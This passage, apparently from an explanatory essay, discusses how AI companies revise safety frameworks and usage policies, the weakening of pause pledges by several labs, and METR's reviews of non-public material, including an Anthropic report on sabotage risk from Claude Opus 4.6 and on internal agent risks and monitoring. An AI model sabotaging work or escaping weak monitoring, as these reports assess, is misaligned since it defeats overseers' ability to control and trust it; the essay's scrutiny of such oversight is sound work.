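The rewritten scaling policy took effect on the day Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two restrictions on military use. Within the same week, Anthropic gave up a central promise about its own conduct and risked a great deal of money to keep two rules for a customer. Its public usage policy stayed the same throughout, while the scaling policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Evidently, a provider can have reasons to revise one document that don't affect the other.

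Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's finding that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped commitments to pause. These four companies still have the four highest grades in the index. DeepSeek and Mistral never published a framework, so they had no such pledge to weaken, and a count of broken promises would make them look more reliable than Anthropic.

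### What non-public evidence can add

Scorecards depend mainly on what companies disclose, but METR has also assessed material that the public can't see. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR drew on public sources such as the model's system card, its own tests of the model, and an unpublished version of the report.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic report, on the catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR published both its original review and an updated one, which accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It promised to revise the review again if the published changes materially affected its opinions.

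Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. METR stated that, except where noted, the report left out no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. Readers therefore learn whether the material they can't see affected those conclusions.

Such access could reveal errors that a public scorecard can't. If a company's monitoring were weaker than its published documents suggest, even someone who had read all of them would overrate it, and a better grading method wouldn't help.

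METR still depends on companies to give it access, and outsiders have to trust its account of evidence they can't see. Its reviews of Anthropic also concern dangers from the models, such as sabotage, not how the company enforces its usage policy. A reviewer with similar access could find out much of the missing information about enforcement, including the thresholds for bans, which customers have exceptions, and what share of a random sample of unflagged accounts contains violations.
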